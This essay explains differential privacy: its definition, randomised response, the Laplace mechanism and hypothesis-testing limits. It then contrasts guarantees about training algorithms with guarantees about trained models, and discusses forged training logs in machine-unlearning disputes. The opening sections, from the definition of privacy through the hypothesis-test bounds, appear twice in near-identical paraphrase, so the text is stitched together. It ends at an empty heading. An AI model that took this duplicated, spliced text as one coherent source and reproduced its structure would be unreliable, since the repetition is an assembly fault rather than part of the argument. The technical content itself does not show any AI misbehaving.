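# Differential privacy as a template for other provable properties of AI systems

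## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for algorithms that compute something from data about people, such as a table of counts, an average or a trained model. An algorithm satisfies it when the probabilities of its possible outputs stay almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith formulated its core in 2006. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) identifies the tabulations of the 2020 United States census as its most prominent use so far. Several companies have also adopted it.

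Differential privacy is of interest outside privacy because few properties of machine learning systems resemble it. Researchers can define it exactly, prove that an algorithm has it, work out what happens when several such algorithms run on the same data, and design experiments that could show a claimed guarantee to be false. An AI system's honesty and its willingness to accept correction have no agreed definitions of this kind. Whether they could have them depends on which features of differential privacy make such proofs and tests possible. The definition looks odd at first, and is easiest to understand by starting from the more ambitious goal it replaced.

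### The aim that failed

Publishers of statistics long tried to protect people by deleting names and other identifiers. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes cases where this failed. One researcher found the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" hospital data with the voter roll. Others identified Netflix subscribers by matching their film ratings with a public film website. Publishing only totals can also reveal private information. Someone who asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it, can subtract the second answer from the first to learn whether X has it.

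In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a disclosure occurs whenever a data release lets somebody determine a person's record more accurately than they could without it. Later writers turned this into the goal that access to a database should reveal nothing about an individual that could not be learned without access. Dalenius himself was less hopeful, remarking that arguably "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics" (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*).

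The goal was reasonable, since cryptographers achieve something very similar. Under semantic security, the standard requirement for encryption, someone who intercepts a coded message learns nothing about its content that they could not have worked out without it. But Dwork, in *Differential Privacy* (2006), proved that no useful statistical release can offer the same protection against an attacker with side information. In her example, a person's exact height is private, and a database yields the average heights of women of different nationalities. The attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little alone, but combined with the published average it gives Gross's height. Gross need not be in the database, so leaving her out would not have protected her.

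*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the full proof, which generalises the trick to any release and any secret. A useful release teaches its reader something unpredictable, which can be written as a string of bits, such as 0110. A hypothetical helper knows the whole database and wants to leak a secret, 1011, to the attacker. The helper adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying and hands over the result, 1101. To anyone without the release, 1101 fits every four-bit secret equally well. The attacker, who has the release, undoes the addition and recovers 1011. (Cryptographers call a random key of this sort a one-time pad.) Real statistics are not uniformly random, so the proof first extracts a shorter, nearly uniform string from them. Blurring the statistics a little does not prevent the leak, because an error-correcting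 construction lets the helper and attacker derive the same key from slightly different answers.

Nobody expects to meet this helper in practice, and Dwork and Naor call the adversary "arguably contrived". Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds regardless of what the attacker already knows and also leaves the release useful. Encryption can offer such a guarantee because the recipient holds a key that the eavesdropper lacks. In statistics the analyst and the attacker are the same person, so the attacker learns everything the analyst learns from the release.

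### From one world to two

Under differential privacy, a data holder can promise people that taking part in a study will make almost no difference to them, but not that the study's findings won't harm them. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains this with a parable about a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. The study has harmed her, though it may also have helped her if she now quits. But her premiums would have risen even if she had refused to take part, because the harm comes from the finding, and her record contributed almost nothing to it. The only way to rule out this kind of harm would be to run a study that taught nobody anything about smokers.

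The comparison is therefore between two worlds, one in which the dataset contains Mary's record and one in which it does not. The release must be "almost" the same in both, and Geambasu explains the need for that word in *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, a graduate course at Columbia University, by trying weaker and weaker versions of Dalenius's aim. If the release had to be exactly the same in both worlds for every person, one could remove people one at a time until nobody was left without ever changing the release, so it could not depend on the data at all. If the promise covered only most people, an algorithm could keep it by publishing the full records of a small random sample, which would expose everyone in the sample. The version that works covers every person in the dataset and limits how confidently anyone can learn something from the release that they would not have learned if that person's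 record had been left out.

### The definition

A randomised algorithm is a procedure whose output is random given its input. Such an algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, read "epsilon, delta", if for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Depending on the author, this means either that one dataset has an extra record or that both have the same size and one record has different contents, and the choice affects the constants. Since the condition covers every pair, it also holds with x and y swapped, so neither probability can be much larger than the other.

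The words "every pair" make this a worst-case guarantee. It doesn't depend on the data being typical, so a person with a very rare disease gets the same protection as anyone else. The words "every set S" extend the guarantee to harms that the data holder never thought of. For example, S could be all the outputs that would lead an insurer to refuse Mary cover. What the insurer knows about her from other sources may affect which outputs belong in S, but the inequality holds for any S. If the chance of a refusal is 2% without Mary's record, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 it is at most about 2.2% with it. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds after post-processing, which is any further computation on the output that does not use the records again.

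The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own coin flips, which are the one source of uncertainty that the data holder controls. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the data arose or what the attacker believes. An algorithm without randomness therefore cannot qualify unless it ignores its data. Dwork and Roth's argument starts with a deterministic algorithm that gives different answers on two datasets. If we change the first dataset into the second, one record at a time, at least one of those changes must alter the answer. An attacker who knows all the other records, and knows that the dataset is one of the two on either side of that change, can work out the remaining record from the answer.

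Epsilon bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For small values, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows the probability of any outcome to change by about a tenth. When δ is zero, the factor for a group of k people grows to e^(kε). If it didn't grow, replacing the entire population would leave the output nearly unchanged. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) points out that if ε is far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, even two datasets with no record in common give nearly the same output, which makes the release useless. Cryptographers normally want leakage that vanishes faster than any such fraction, but differential privacy must allow a noticeable amount for anyone to learn anything from the data. How much to accept is a policy decision.

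Delta is a small probability added to the bound set by ε. With δ = 0, an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on its neighbours, and so, by repeating the argument, on every dataset. A positive δ relaxes this requirement, and some convenient kinds of noise need one. But δ has to be tiny, because an algorithm that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Dwork and Roth therefore call values around 1/n very dangerous. Geambasu's rule of thumb is δ = 1/n².

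### Two algorithms that satisfy it

The oldest example of differential privacy is randomised response, which social scientists use to ask about illegal or embarrassing conduct and which predates the definition by decades. Each participant flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. The reported answer matches the truth with probability 3/4, because participants answer truthfully half the time and the second flip happens to give the true answer in another quarter of cases.

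The two neighbouring inputs are a participant who has broken the law and the same participant with a clean record. The first answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. The probabilities are reversed for "no". The ratio is 3 for either answer, so the method is differentially private with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A "yes" is weak evidence of guilt, and an observer who initially put the chance of guilt at 10% should raise it to 25%.

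The researcher can still estimate the proportion of guilty participants, because they know exactly how much noise the procedure adds. If a fraction p of participants are guilty, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. Doubling the observed share and subtracting one half therefore gives an estimate of p. If 350 people out of 1,000 say "yes", the estimate is 20%.

Randomised response also shows that δ is not the probability that the ε-bound fails, though it is commonly misread that way. With ε set to 1 instead of 1.1, the condition holds with δ of about 0.07, since 3/4 exceeds e times 1/4 by that much. Yet the log ratio is 1.1 in size, and so above ε, on every run. Sarwate and colleagues note that keeping the log ratio within ε with probability at least 1 − δ is sufficient to satisfy the definition, but not necessary.

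In the second example, a trusted data holder collects everyone's true answers and adds noise once, to the total. Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero and has density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b sets the spread. For a count, they set b = 1/ε. Suppose ε = 0.5, so b = 2, and 41 people in the dataset have some condition, or 40 if one person's record were different. If the published figure is 43.7, its density is proportional to e^(−2.7/2) when the true count is 41 and to e^(−3.7/2) when it is 40, a ratio of e^0.5. Figures between 40 and 41 give a smaller ratio, and no figure gives a larger one, because moving the peak by 1 changes its distance to any point by at most 1.

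The loss of accuracy is modest. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, here 2, and exceeds 6 about one time in twenty. Its size does not depend on how many people are in the dataset, so it would make a count of 5 unreliable but hardly affect a count of 5,000. The noise also makes the subtraction attack on X less effective, because it is added separately to each of the two sickle cell counts, though the two answers together reveal more than either alone.

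For other numerical queries Dwork and colleagues scale the noise to the sensitivity of the query, meaning the most that one record can change the true answer, and set b to the sensitivity divided by ε. A histogram shows how much this can save. It may have a thousand bars, but moving one person from one bar to another changes only two of them, by 1 each, so the sensitivity is 2 and each bar needs only a little noise. (If neighbours differ by the presence of a record, only one bar changes and the sensitivity is 1.)

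### A limit on every test

The definition has an equivalent form that many people find easier to interpret. Imagine an observer who sees the output and must decide whether Mary's record was in the data. The observer can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, saying that she was in when she was not, and a miss, saying that she was out when she was in. Let S be the set of outputs on which the observer says "in". Putting S into the definition, and then putting in all the outputs outside S with the two worlds swapped, gives the two inequalities that Sarwate and colleagues take as their starting point:

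e^ε · (false alarm rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ

(false alarm rate) + e^ε · (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ.

No test can beat these bounds, however much computing power it uses. Geambasu attributes the equivalence to 2010 work by Wasserman and Zhou.

If δ is zero and the false alarm rate is held to 5%, an observer can detect Mary's presence at most 5.5% of the time when ε = 0.1, which is hardly better than guessing. The limit rises to 15% when ε = ln 3 and to over 99% when ε = 5, at which point the guarantee rules out almost nothing. If false alarms and missed detections have equal rates, each rate is at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is one quarter for ε = ln 3. Randomised response meets that limit exactly, since an observer who takes every answer at face value is wrong a quarter of the time. Error rates can be measured, so an attack that tells the two worlds apart better than a claimed ε allows can refute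 the claim.

A large ε does not prove that an algorithm leaks, and I think most practitioners would agree that it leaves the question open. Dwork and Roth observe that failing the definition even at ε = 15 means only that some output is far more likely on one dataset than on a neighbouring one, and the datasets may be contrived or the output very rare.

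## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for algorithms that use data about people to compute something, such as a table of counts, an average or a trained model. An algorithm satisfies the definition when the probabilities of its possible outputs stay almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith set out its core in 2006. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the tabulations of the 2020 United States census as its most prominent use so far. Several companies have also adopted it.

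The definition is interesting outside privacy because few properties of machine learning systems resemble it. Researchers can state it exactly, prove that an algorithm satisfies it, work out what happens when several such algorithms run on the same data, and design experiments that could show a claimed guarantee to be false. There is no agreed definition of this kind for honesty or for an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Whether they could have one depends on which features of differential privacy make all this possible. The definition of differential privacy looks odd at first, and it is easiest to understand by starting from the more ambitious goal it replaced.

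### The aim that failed

Publishers of statistics long tried to protect people by deleting names and other identifiers. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe cases in which this failed. One researcher found the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymised" medical data with the voter roll. Others identified Netflix subscribers by matching their film ratings with those on a public film website. Publishing only totals doesn't solve the problem. If someone can find out how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it, they can subtract the second number from the first to learn whether X has the trait.

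In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets somebody determine a person's record more accurately than they could without the release. Later writers turned this into a goal: nobody should learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without access to it. Dalenius himself doubted that this was achievable, remarking that arguably "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics" (quoted in Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024, *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*).

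The goal was reasonable, since cryptographers achieve something very similar. Under semantic security, a standard requirement for encryption, someone who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing about its content that they could not have worked out without it. But Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful statistical release can do the same against an attacker with side information. In her example, a person's exact height counts as private, and a database yields the average heights of women of different nationalities. The attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but combined with the published average it gives Gross's height. Gross need not be in the database for this to happen, so leaving her out would not have protected her.

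*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the full proof, which generalises the trick to any release and any secret. A useful release contains information that its reader could not have predicted. Suppose this information is the bit string 0110, and a helper who knows the whole database wants to leak the secret 1011 to the attacker. The helper adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying and gives the attacker the result, 1101. To anyone without the release, 1101 is noise that fits every four-bit secret equally well. The attacker, who has the release, can undo the addition and recover 1011. Cryptographers call a random key used this way, here 0110, a one-time pad. Real statistics are not uniformly random, so the proof first extracts a shorter, nearly uniform string from them. Blurring the statistics a little does not prevent the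 leak, because an error-correcting construction lets the helper and attacker derive the same key from slightly different answers.

Nobody expects to meet this helper in practice, and Dwork and Naor call the adversary "arguably contrived". Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds regardless of what the attacker already knows and still leaves the release useful. The theorem doesn't apply to encryption, because the recipient holds a key that the eavesdropper lacks. In statistics the analyst and the attacker are the same person, so the attacker learns whatever the analyst learns from the release.

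### From one world to two

With differential privacy, a data holder can promise people that taking part in a study will make almost no difference to them, but not that its findings won't harm them. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates this with a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. The study has harmed her, though it may also have helped her if she now quits. But her premiums would have risen just the same if she had refused to take part, because the harm comes from the finding, and her record contributed next to nothing to it. The only way to rule out this kind of harm would be for the study to teach nobody anything about smokers.

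The comparison is therefore between two worlds, one in which the dataset contains Mary's record and one in which it does not. The word "almost" is essential, as Geambasu shows in *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, a graduate course at Columbia University, by trying weaker and weaker versions of Dalenius's aim. If the release had to be exactly the same in both worlds for every person, one could remove people one at a time until nobody was left without ever changing the release, so it could not depend on the data at all. If the promise covered only most people, an algorithm could keep it by publishing the full records of a small random sample, exposing everyone in it. The version that avoids both problems covers every person in the dataset and limits how confidently anyone can learn something from the release that they would not have learned if that person's record were absent.

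### The definition

A randomised algorithm is a procedure whose output is random given its input. Such an algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, read "epsilon, delta", if for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. In some definitions, this means that one dataset has an extra record, and in others that both have the same size but one record has different contents. The choice affects the constants. The condition applies to every pair of neighbours, including x and y with their roles swapped, so neither probability can be much larger than the other.

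The guarantee is worst-case because it covers "every pair". It does not depend on the data being typical, and it protects a person with a very rare disease as much as anyone else. It also covers harms that the data holder never thought of, since it applies to "every set S". For example, let S be all the outputs that would lead an insurer to refuse Mary cover. What the insurer knows about her from other sources affects which outputs belong in S, but the inequality holds for any S. If the chance of a refusal is 2% without Mary's record, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 it is at most about 2.2% with her record. By the same reasoning, the guarantee survives post-processing, which is any further computation on the output that does not look at the records again.

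The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arose or what the attacker believes. This matters because those choices are the only source of uncertainty that the data holder controls. It also means that a deterministic algorithm cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its data. To show this, Dwork and Roth suppose that such an algorithm gives different answers on two datasets, and change the first dataset into the second one record at a time. At some step, changing a single record must change the answer. An attacker who knows that the dataset is either the one just before that step or the one just after can use the answer to learn the record that differs.

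Epsilon bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For small values, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 lets the probability of any outcome change by about a tenth. When δ is zero, the factor for a group of k people is e^(kε). It has to grow with k, because otherwise replacing the entire population would barely change the output. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006) that if ε is far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, even two datasets with no record in common give nearly the same output, which makes the release worthless. Cryptographers normally want leakage to vanish faster than any such fraction, but a differentially private release has to leak a noticeable amount for anyone to learn anything from it, and how much to accept is a matter of policy.

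Delta is a small probability added to the bound set by ε. With δ = 0, an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on its neighbours, and so on through all datasets. A positive δ relaxes this requirement, and some convenient kinds of noise need it. But δ has to be tiny, because an algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Dwork and Roth therefore call values around 1/n very dangerous. Geambasu gives 1/n² as a rule of thumb.

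### Two algorithms that satisfy it

Social scientists used a differentially private method, randomised response, to ask about illegal or embarrassing conduct decades before differential privacy was defined. Each participant flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The reported answer matches the truth with probability 3/4, because participants answer truthfully half the time and the second flip gives the true answer by chance another quarter of the time.

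The two neighbouring inputs are a participant who has broken the law and the same participant with a clean record. The lawbreaker answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and "no" with probability 1/4, and the innocent participant does the reverse. For either answer, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so the method is differentially private with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A "yes" is weak evidence of guilt. An observer who initially thought the participant had a 10% chance of being guilty should raise that to 25% after hearing "yes".

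The researcher can still estimate the share of guilty participants, because the researcher knows how the noise was generated. If a fraction p of participants are guilty, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. Doubling the observed share and subtracting one half therefore gives an estimate of p. If 350 people out of 1,000 answer "yes", the estimate is 20%.

Randomised response also shows why it is wrong to read δ, as people often do, as the probability that the ε-bound fails. If ε is set to 1 instead of 1.1, the condition holds with δ of about 0.07, since 3/4 exceeds e times 1/4 by that much. Yet the log ratio is 1.1 in size, and so above 1, on every run. Sarwate and colleagues note that an algorithm satisfies the definition if its log ratio stays within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but that the converse is false.

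Participants in randomised response need not trust anybody. If they trust a data holder with their true answers, the data holder can add noise once, to the total, and get a far more accurate figure. Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b sets the spread. For a count they set b = 1/ε. To see why this works, take ε = 0.5, so b = 2, and suppose that 41 people in the dataset have some condition, or 40 if one of them had a different record. If the published figure is 43.7, its density is proportional to e^(−2.7/2) for a true count of 41 and to e^(−3.7/2) for a true count of 40, so the ratio is e^0.5. No published figure gives a larger ratio, because moving the peak by 1 changes its distance to any point by at most 1.

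The loss of accuracy is modest. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, here 2, and exceeds 6 about one time in twenty. Its size does not depend on how many people are in the dataset, so it would badly distort a count of 5 but hardly affect a count of 5,000. The noise also makes the subtraction attack on X less effective, because each of the two sickle cell counts now has its own noise. The two answers together still reveal more than either alone.

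For other numerical queries Dwork and colleagues scale the noise to the sensitivity of the query, meaning the most that one record can change the true answer, and set b to the sensitivity divided by ε. A histogram shows how much this can save. It may have a thousand bars, but moving one person from one bar to another changes only two of them, by 1 each, so the sensitivity is 2 and each bar needs only a little noise. (If neighbours differ by the presence of a record, only one bar changes and the sensitivity is 1.)

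### A limit on every test

The definition has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Imagine an observer who sees the output and must decide whether Mary's record was in the data. The observer can raise a false alarm, deciding that she was in when she was not, or miss her, deciding that she was out when she was in. Let S be the set of outputs on which the observer decides "in". Putting S into the definition, and then putting in all the outputs outside S with the two worlds swapped, gives the two inequalities from which Sarwate and colleagues start:

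e^ε · (false alarm rate) + (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ

(false alarm rate) + e^ε · (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ.

No test can beat these bounds, however much computing power it uses. Geambasu credits the equivalence to 2010 work by Wasserman and Zhou.

If δ is zero and the false alarm rate is 5%, an observer can detect Mary's presence at most 5.5% of the time when ε = 0.1, hardly better than guessing. The limit rises to 15% when ε = ln 3 and to over 99% when ε = 5, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing. If the false alarm and miss rates are equal, each is at least 1/(1 + e^ε), or one quarter for ε = ln 3. Randomised response meets this lower bound exactly, since an observer who takes every answer at face value is wrong a quarter of the time. Because error rates can be measured, an attack that tells the two worlds apart better than a claimed ε allows can refute the claim.

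A large ε means that the proof no longer protects anyone, so any confidence in the algorithm needs another basis, but it does not prove that the algorithm leaks. Dwork and Roth observe that failing the definition even at ε = 15 means only that some pair of neighbours and some output give a huge ratio, and the pair may be contrived or the output very rare.

The bound also applies to one record at a time, which matters when records resemble each other. Bailie and colleagues show that if an observer already knows every other record, seeing the output raises the probability of any value of the remaining one by a factor of at most e^ε. Without that condition, the factor can reach e^(nε) for n records. Suppose the four members of a household have either all broken the law or all obeyed it, and each takes part in the coin survey. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of guilt by 3, so four multiply them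 by 81. This is consistent with differential privacy, because if any one member had not taken part, the other three answers would still have multiplied the odds by 27.

### Four choices behind the definition

Bailie and colleagues express differential privacy as a requirement that the distance between the output distributions on two datasets be at most ε times the distance between the datasets. This definition leaves several parts open, so anyone who wants a guarantee of the same family has to choose what may vary between the inputs, how to measure distance between the output distributions, which cases the bound covers, and what object the guarantee describes.

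In the classic version of differential privacy, the datasets being compared differ in one record. A record can be a person's whole viewing history or a single film rating, and a guarantee for a single rating does not protect the person's general taste in films.

Cryptographers would usually measure the distance between output distributions by statistical distance, the largest difference in probability over all events. Dwork and colleagues reject this measure because of an algorithm that publishes one random record. Its output distributions on neighbouring datasets are only 1/n apart in statistical distance, yet every run exposes somebody. The log ratio of the probabilities detects this exposure because it is infinite when a neighbouring dataset lacks the published record and so could not produce that output.

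The classic bound holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that would never occur in practice. Weaker variants cover only datasets that agree with totals already public, or only the neighbours of the actual dataset. These variants can use less noise, but their guarantees then depend on facts about the data.

Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm, not of its output. Earlier methods judged the published table. Under k-anonymity, every row must match at least k − 1 others in the columns that could identify a person, and anyone can check this by reading the table. *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4*, a set of course notes, concludes from the failures of such methods that one has to restrict the process that produces the output, because restricting the output's form is not enough. The drawback is that nobody can establish differential privacy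 by inspecting an output. A published count of 43 may be the rounded result of the Laplace algorithm or an exact count printed by a clerk.

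## Guarantees about training algorithms and guarantees about trained models

Like the published count of 43, a trained model is the output of an algorithm. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Developers sometimes describe a model as "differentially private with ε = 3", but this is shorthand for a claim about the training algorithm, because the model itself has no ε.

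### The same weights from two algorithms

Suppose two algorithms can both release the same file of weights, w. The constant algorithm ignores its data and always releases w, so it has ε = 0. The telltale algorithm releases w if Alice's record is in the data and a different file, v, if it is not. Its probability of releasing w is 1 with Alice's record and 0 without it, so it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ = 1, and every algorithm satisfies the definition when δ = 1.

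Yet when Alice's record is in the data, both algorithms release the same file, w. Someone who knows that w came from the telltale algorithm learns that Alice took part, while someone who knows that it came from the constant algorithm learns nothing about who took part. No one can tell from w alone which algorithm produced it.

ε also doesn't measure how much private information the weights contain. The constant algorithm has ε = 0 even if a programmer copied Alice's medical history into w beforehand. The guarantee covers only what happens inside the algorithm, so it provides little protection unless the algorithm includes every step at which anyone looked at the data.

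Other properties belong to the finished model. One example is the claim that an image classifier gives the same answer for a photograph after any change to the pixels within a certain radius. The weights fix the classifier's answer to every input, so they determine whether the claim is true, regardless of who trained the model and on what data. Checking the claim may take a lot of computation, but it requires only the model. Researchers call a proved radius a robustness certificate.

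Robustness and private training guarantees both compare two runs of an algorithm. A robustness guarantee compares runs of the classifier on two versions of a photograph, and anyone with the weights can do both runs. A private training guarantee compares runs of the training algorithm on two datasets, and the weights come from only one of those runs. A language model that samples its answers at random could have its own ε if the protected information were in its prompt, because the model would then be the algorithm the guarantee applies to.

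### Forging a training history

The distinction became a practical problem when researchers tried to delete people's data from trained models, as privacy law may require. An owner can retrain the model from scratch without that data, which is called exact unlearning. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights to resemble those that retraining would have produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that deletion cannot be defined by this resemblance.

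The argument depends on how developers train neural networks. At each step of stochastic gradient descent, the training program takes a small batch of records, called a minibatch, works out how each record would change the weights, and applies the average of those changes. Since only the average matters, different minibatches can produce the same step. For example, if a model has a single weight and each step moves it towards the minibatch's mean, the minibatches {2, 4} and {1, 5} move the weight by the same amount, because both have a mean of 3. If the 4 is Alice's, the model's owner can truthfully say that training on {1, 5} instead, without her number, would have given the same result.

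A model owner who wants to fake a deletion starts from the log of the real training run, which lists the minibatch used at every step and the resulting weights. Under a scheme called proof of learning, a verifier checks such a log by recomputing each step and accepts it if the results match within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between computers. The owner finds every step that used Alice's record and replaces its minibatch in the log with one that omits her record but produces nearly the same step. The result is a log of a plausible training run that never used Alice's record and ends in the model the owner already had. If matching a retrained model were enough to count as deletion, her record would count as deleted even though the owner had not changed the model.

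Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutes exist when minibatches are large. If the records are independent draws from one distribution, the average step over b records has variance σ²/b, where σ² is the variance of the step for a single record. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average differs from the expected step by more than τ is at most σ²/(bτ²). If two minibatches both give steps within τ of the expected step, their steps are within 2τ of each other, so each minibatch can replace the other at a tolerance of 2τ. As b grows, the chance that an owner can forge an entire log approaches 1. By this bound, a tolerance a thousand times tighter requires minibatches a million times larger. But an owner who can choose b and keep collecting records can meet any tolerance above zero, using a replacement dataset that shares no records with the original.

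They ran a small experiment, training LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and forging steps from various stages of training. For each step, they drew random minibatches that lacked the record and kept the one that came closest to the real result. With minibatches of 1,000 records, the forged weights differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from a pool of only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same method to another dispute, in which a model's owner uses a forged log to deny that a record was in the training data.

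Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. Neither the final weights nor the whole sequence of weights can establish that unlearning happened, so the owner has to show that the deletion procedure has the right properties and that they ran it. Thudi and colleagues compare this to Dwork and colleagues' conclusion that privacy has to be a guarantee about the algorithm that analyses a dataset.

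### How much forging refutes

According to this argument, a training log cannot prove a deletion, and deletion cannot be defined as closeness to a retrained model. Later work has weakened the first claim, at least for the attacks known so far.

An error of 10⁻⁶ has to be judged against the error in an honest log. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured honest errors by recomputing real training runs of four small networks. These errors arise because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the largest errors on the original hardware ranged from about 10⁻⁸ for LeNet to about 10⁻⁶ for a small language model. When the researchers ran the published attacks on these networks and replaced whole minibatches, the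 forged steps had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error.

Replacing one record in a large minibatch was easier, and at low precision some forgeries were as close as an honest recomputation. But training normally uses each record once per pass through the data, so the forger has to replace it in every pass. Early in training, when the record still has a large effect on the step, the forger often found no good substitute.

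To catch forgeries this way, the verifier must know how much error to expect. Suliman and colleagues found that recomputing a run on a different type of graphics processor could produce an error of 10⁻⁶, so a verifier who had seen errors of only 10⁻⁸ on their own machine would reject an honest owner. They report that Baluta and co-authors would accept no error and proved that existing attacks cannot meet that standard. Honest owners can meet it only if the verifier has the original hardware and software.

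Exact forgery was easy with {2, 4} because there was only one weight to match. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that in linear regression, the individual records that exactly reproduce another record's step form a set of measure zero, so a random search over continuous data has zero probability of finding one. For neural networks, Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact substitute made of valid images and labels may be computationally infeasible even if infinitely many exact substitutes exist, but this conjecture does not rule out a better attack.

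The claim about definitions has a different weakness. It refutes the view that a model has unlearned Alice's record if retraining could have produced the same weights, but *Machine Unlearning* (2019) had already framed unlearning in terms of the distribution of models that training produces. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the established form of this definition, which requires the deletion procedure to produce nearly the same distribution of models as retraining without the record. The distributions are over the random choices made in training and deletion, and ε and δ play the same roles as in differential privacy.

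This definition escapes the objection because it compares the probabilities of outcomes after deletion with those after retraining without Alice's record, rather than only requiring that retraining could have produced the model. Suppose training produces model w with probability 0.9 when Alice's record is included and 0.1 when it isn't, and otherwise produces model v. Training can produce either model from either dataset, so an owner holding w could leave it alone and claim that retraining might have produced it. Under the distributional definition with δ = 0, leaving the model alone fails for any ε below ln 9, about 2.2, because w is nine times as likely as it would be after retraining. Leaving the model alone satisfies the definition for every dataset and every record only if the training algorithm is differentially private.

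Thudi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that an owner could pick replacement minibatches with frequencies that make the two distributions match. But that owner would be using a different training algorithm, and the definition compares the deletion procedure with a training algorithm fixed in advance. The distributional definition therefore still works, but as a property of algorithms, which is how Thudi and colleagues wanted to treat it. They accept that deletion methods with proofs of this kind give rigorous guarantees, and ask for evidence that the owner used one.

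Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They argue that forging defeats even exact indistinguishability from retraining, and propose statistical guarantees on the trained model's outputs instead, such as a 1% limit on how often it reveals a user's private information. Anyone with suitable test data could check such a limit without knowing how the model was trained. But their conclusion about forging is too strong, because forging defeats one way of proving a deletion and leaves the distributional guarantee intact.

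Their better argument is that a model can produce the unwanted output even when nothing is wrong with its training history. They show pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants from an image generator whose training data, they say, contained no images of him. Output guarantees also have gaps. Somebody has to specify the harm in advance, and the usual methods assume that real queries resemble the test data, which can fail when someone deliberately probes for the deleted material. And Alice cannot learn from a limit on outputs whether the owner used her data, which is the main concern of data-protection law.

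### Checking the process

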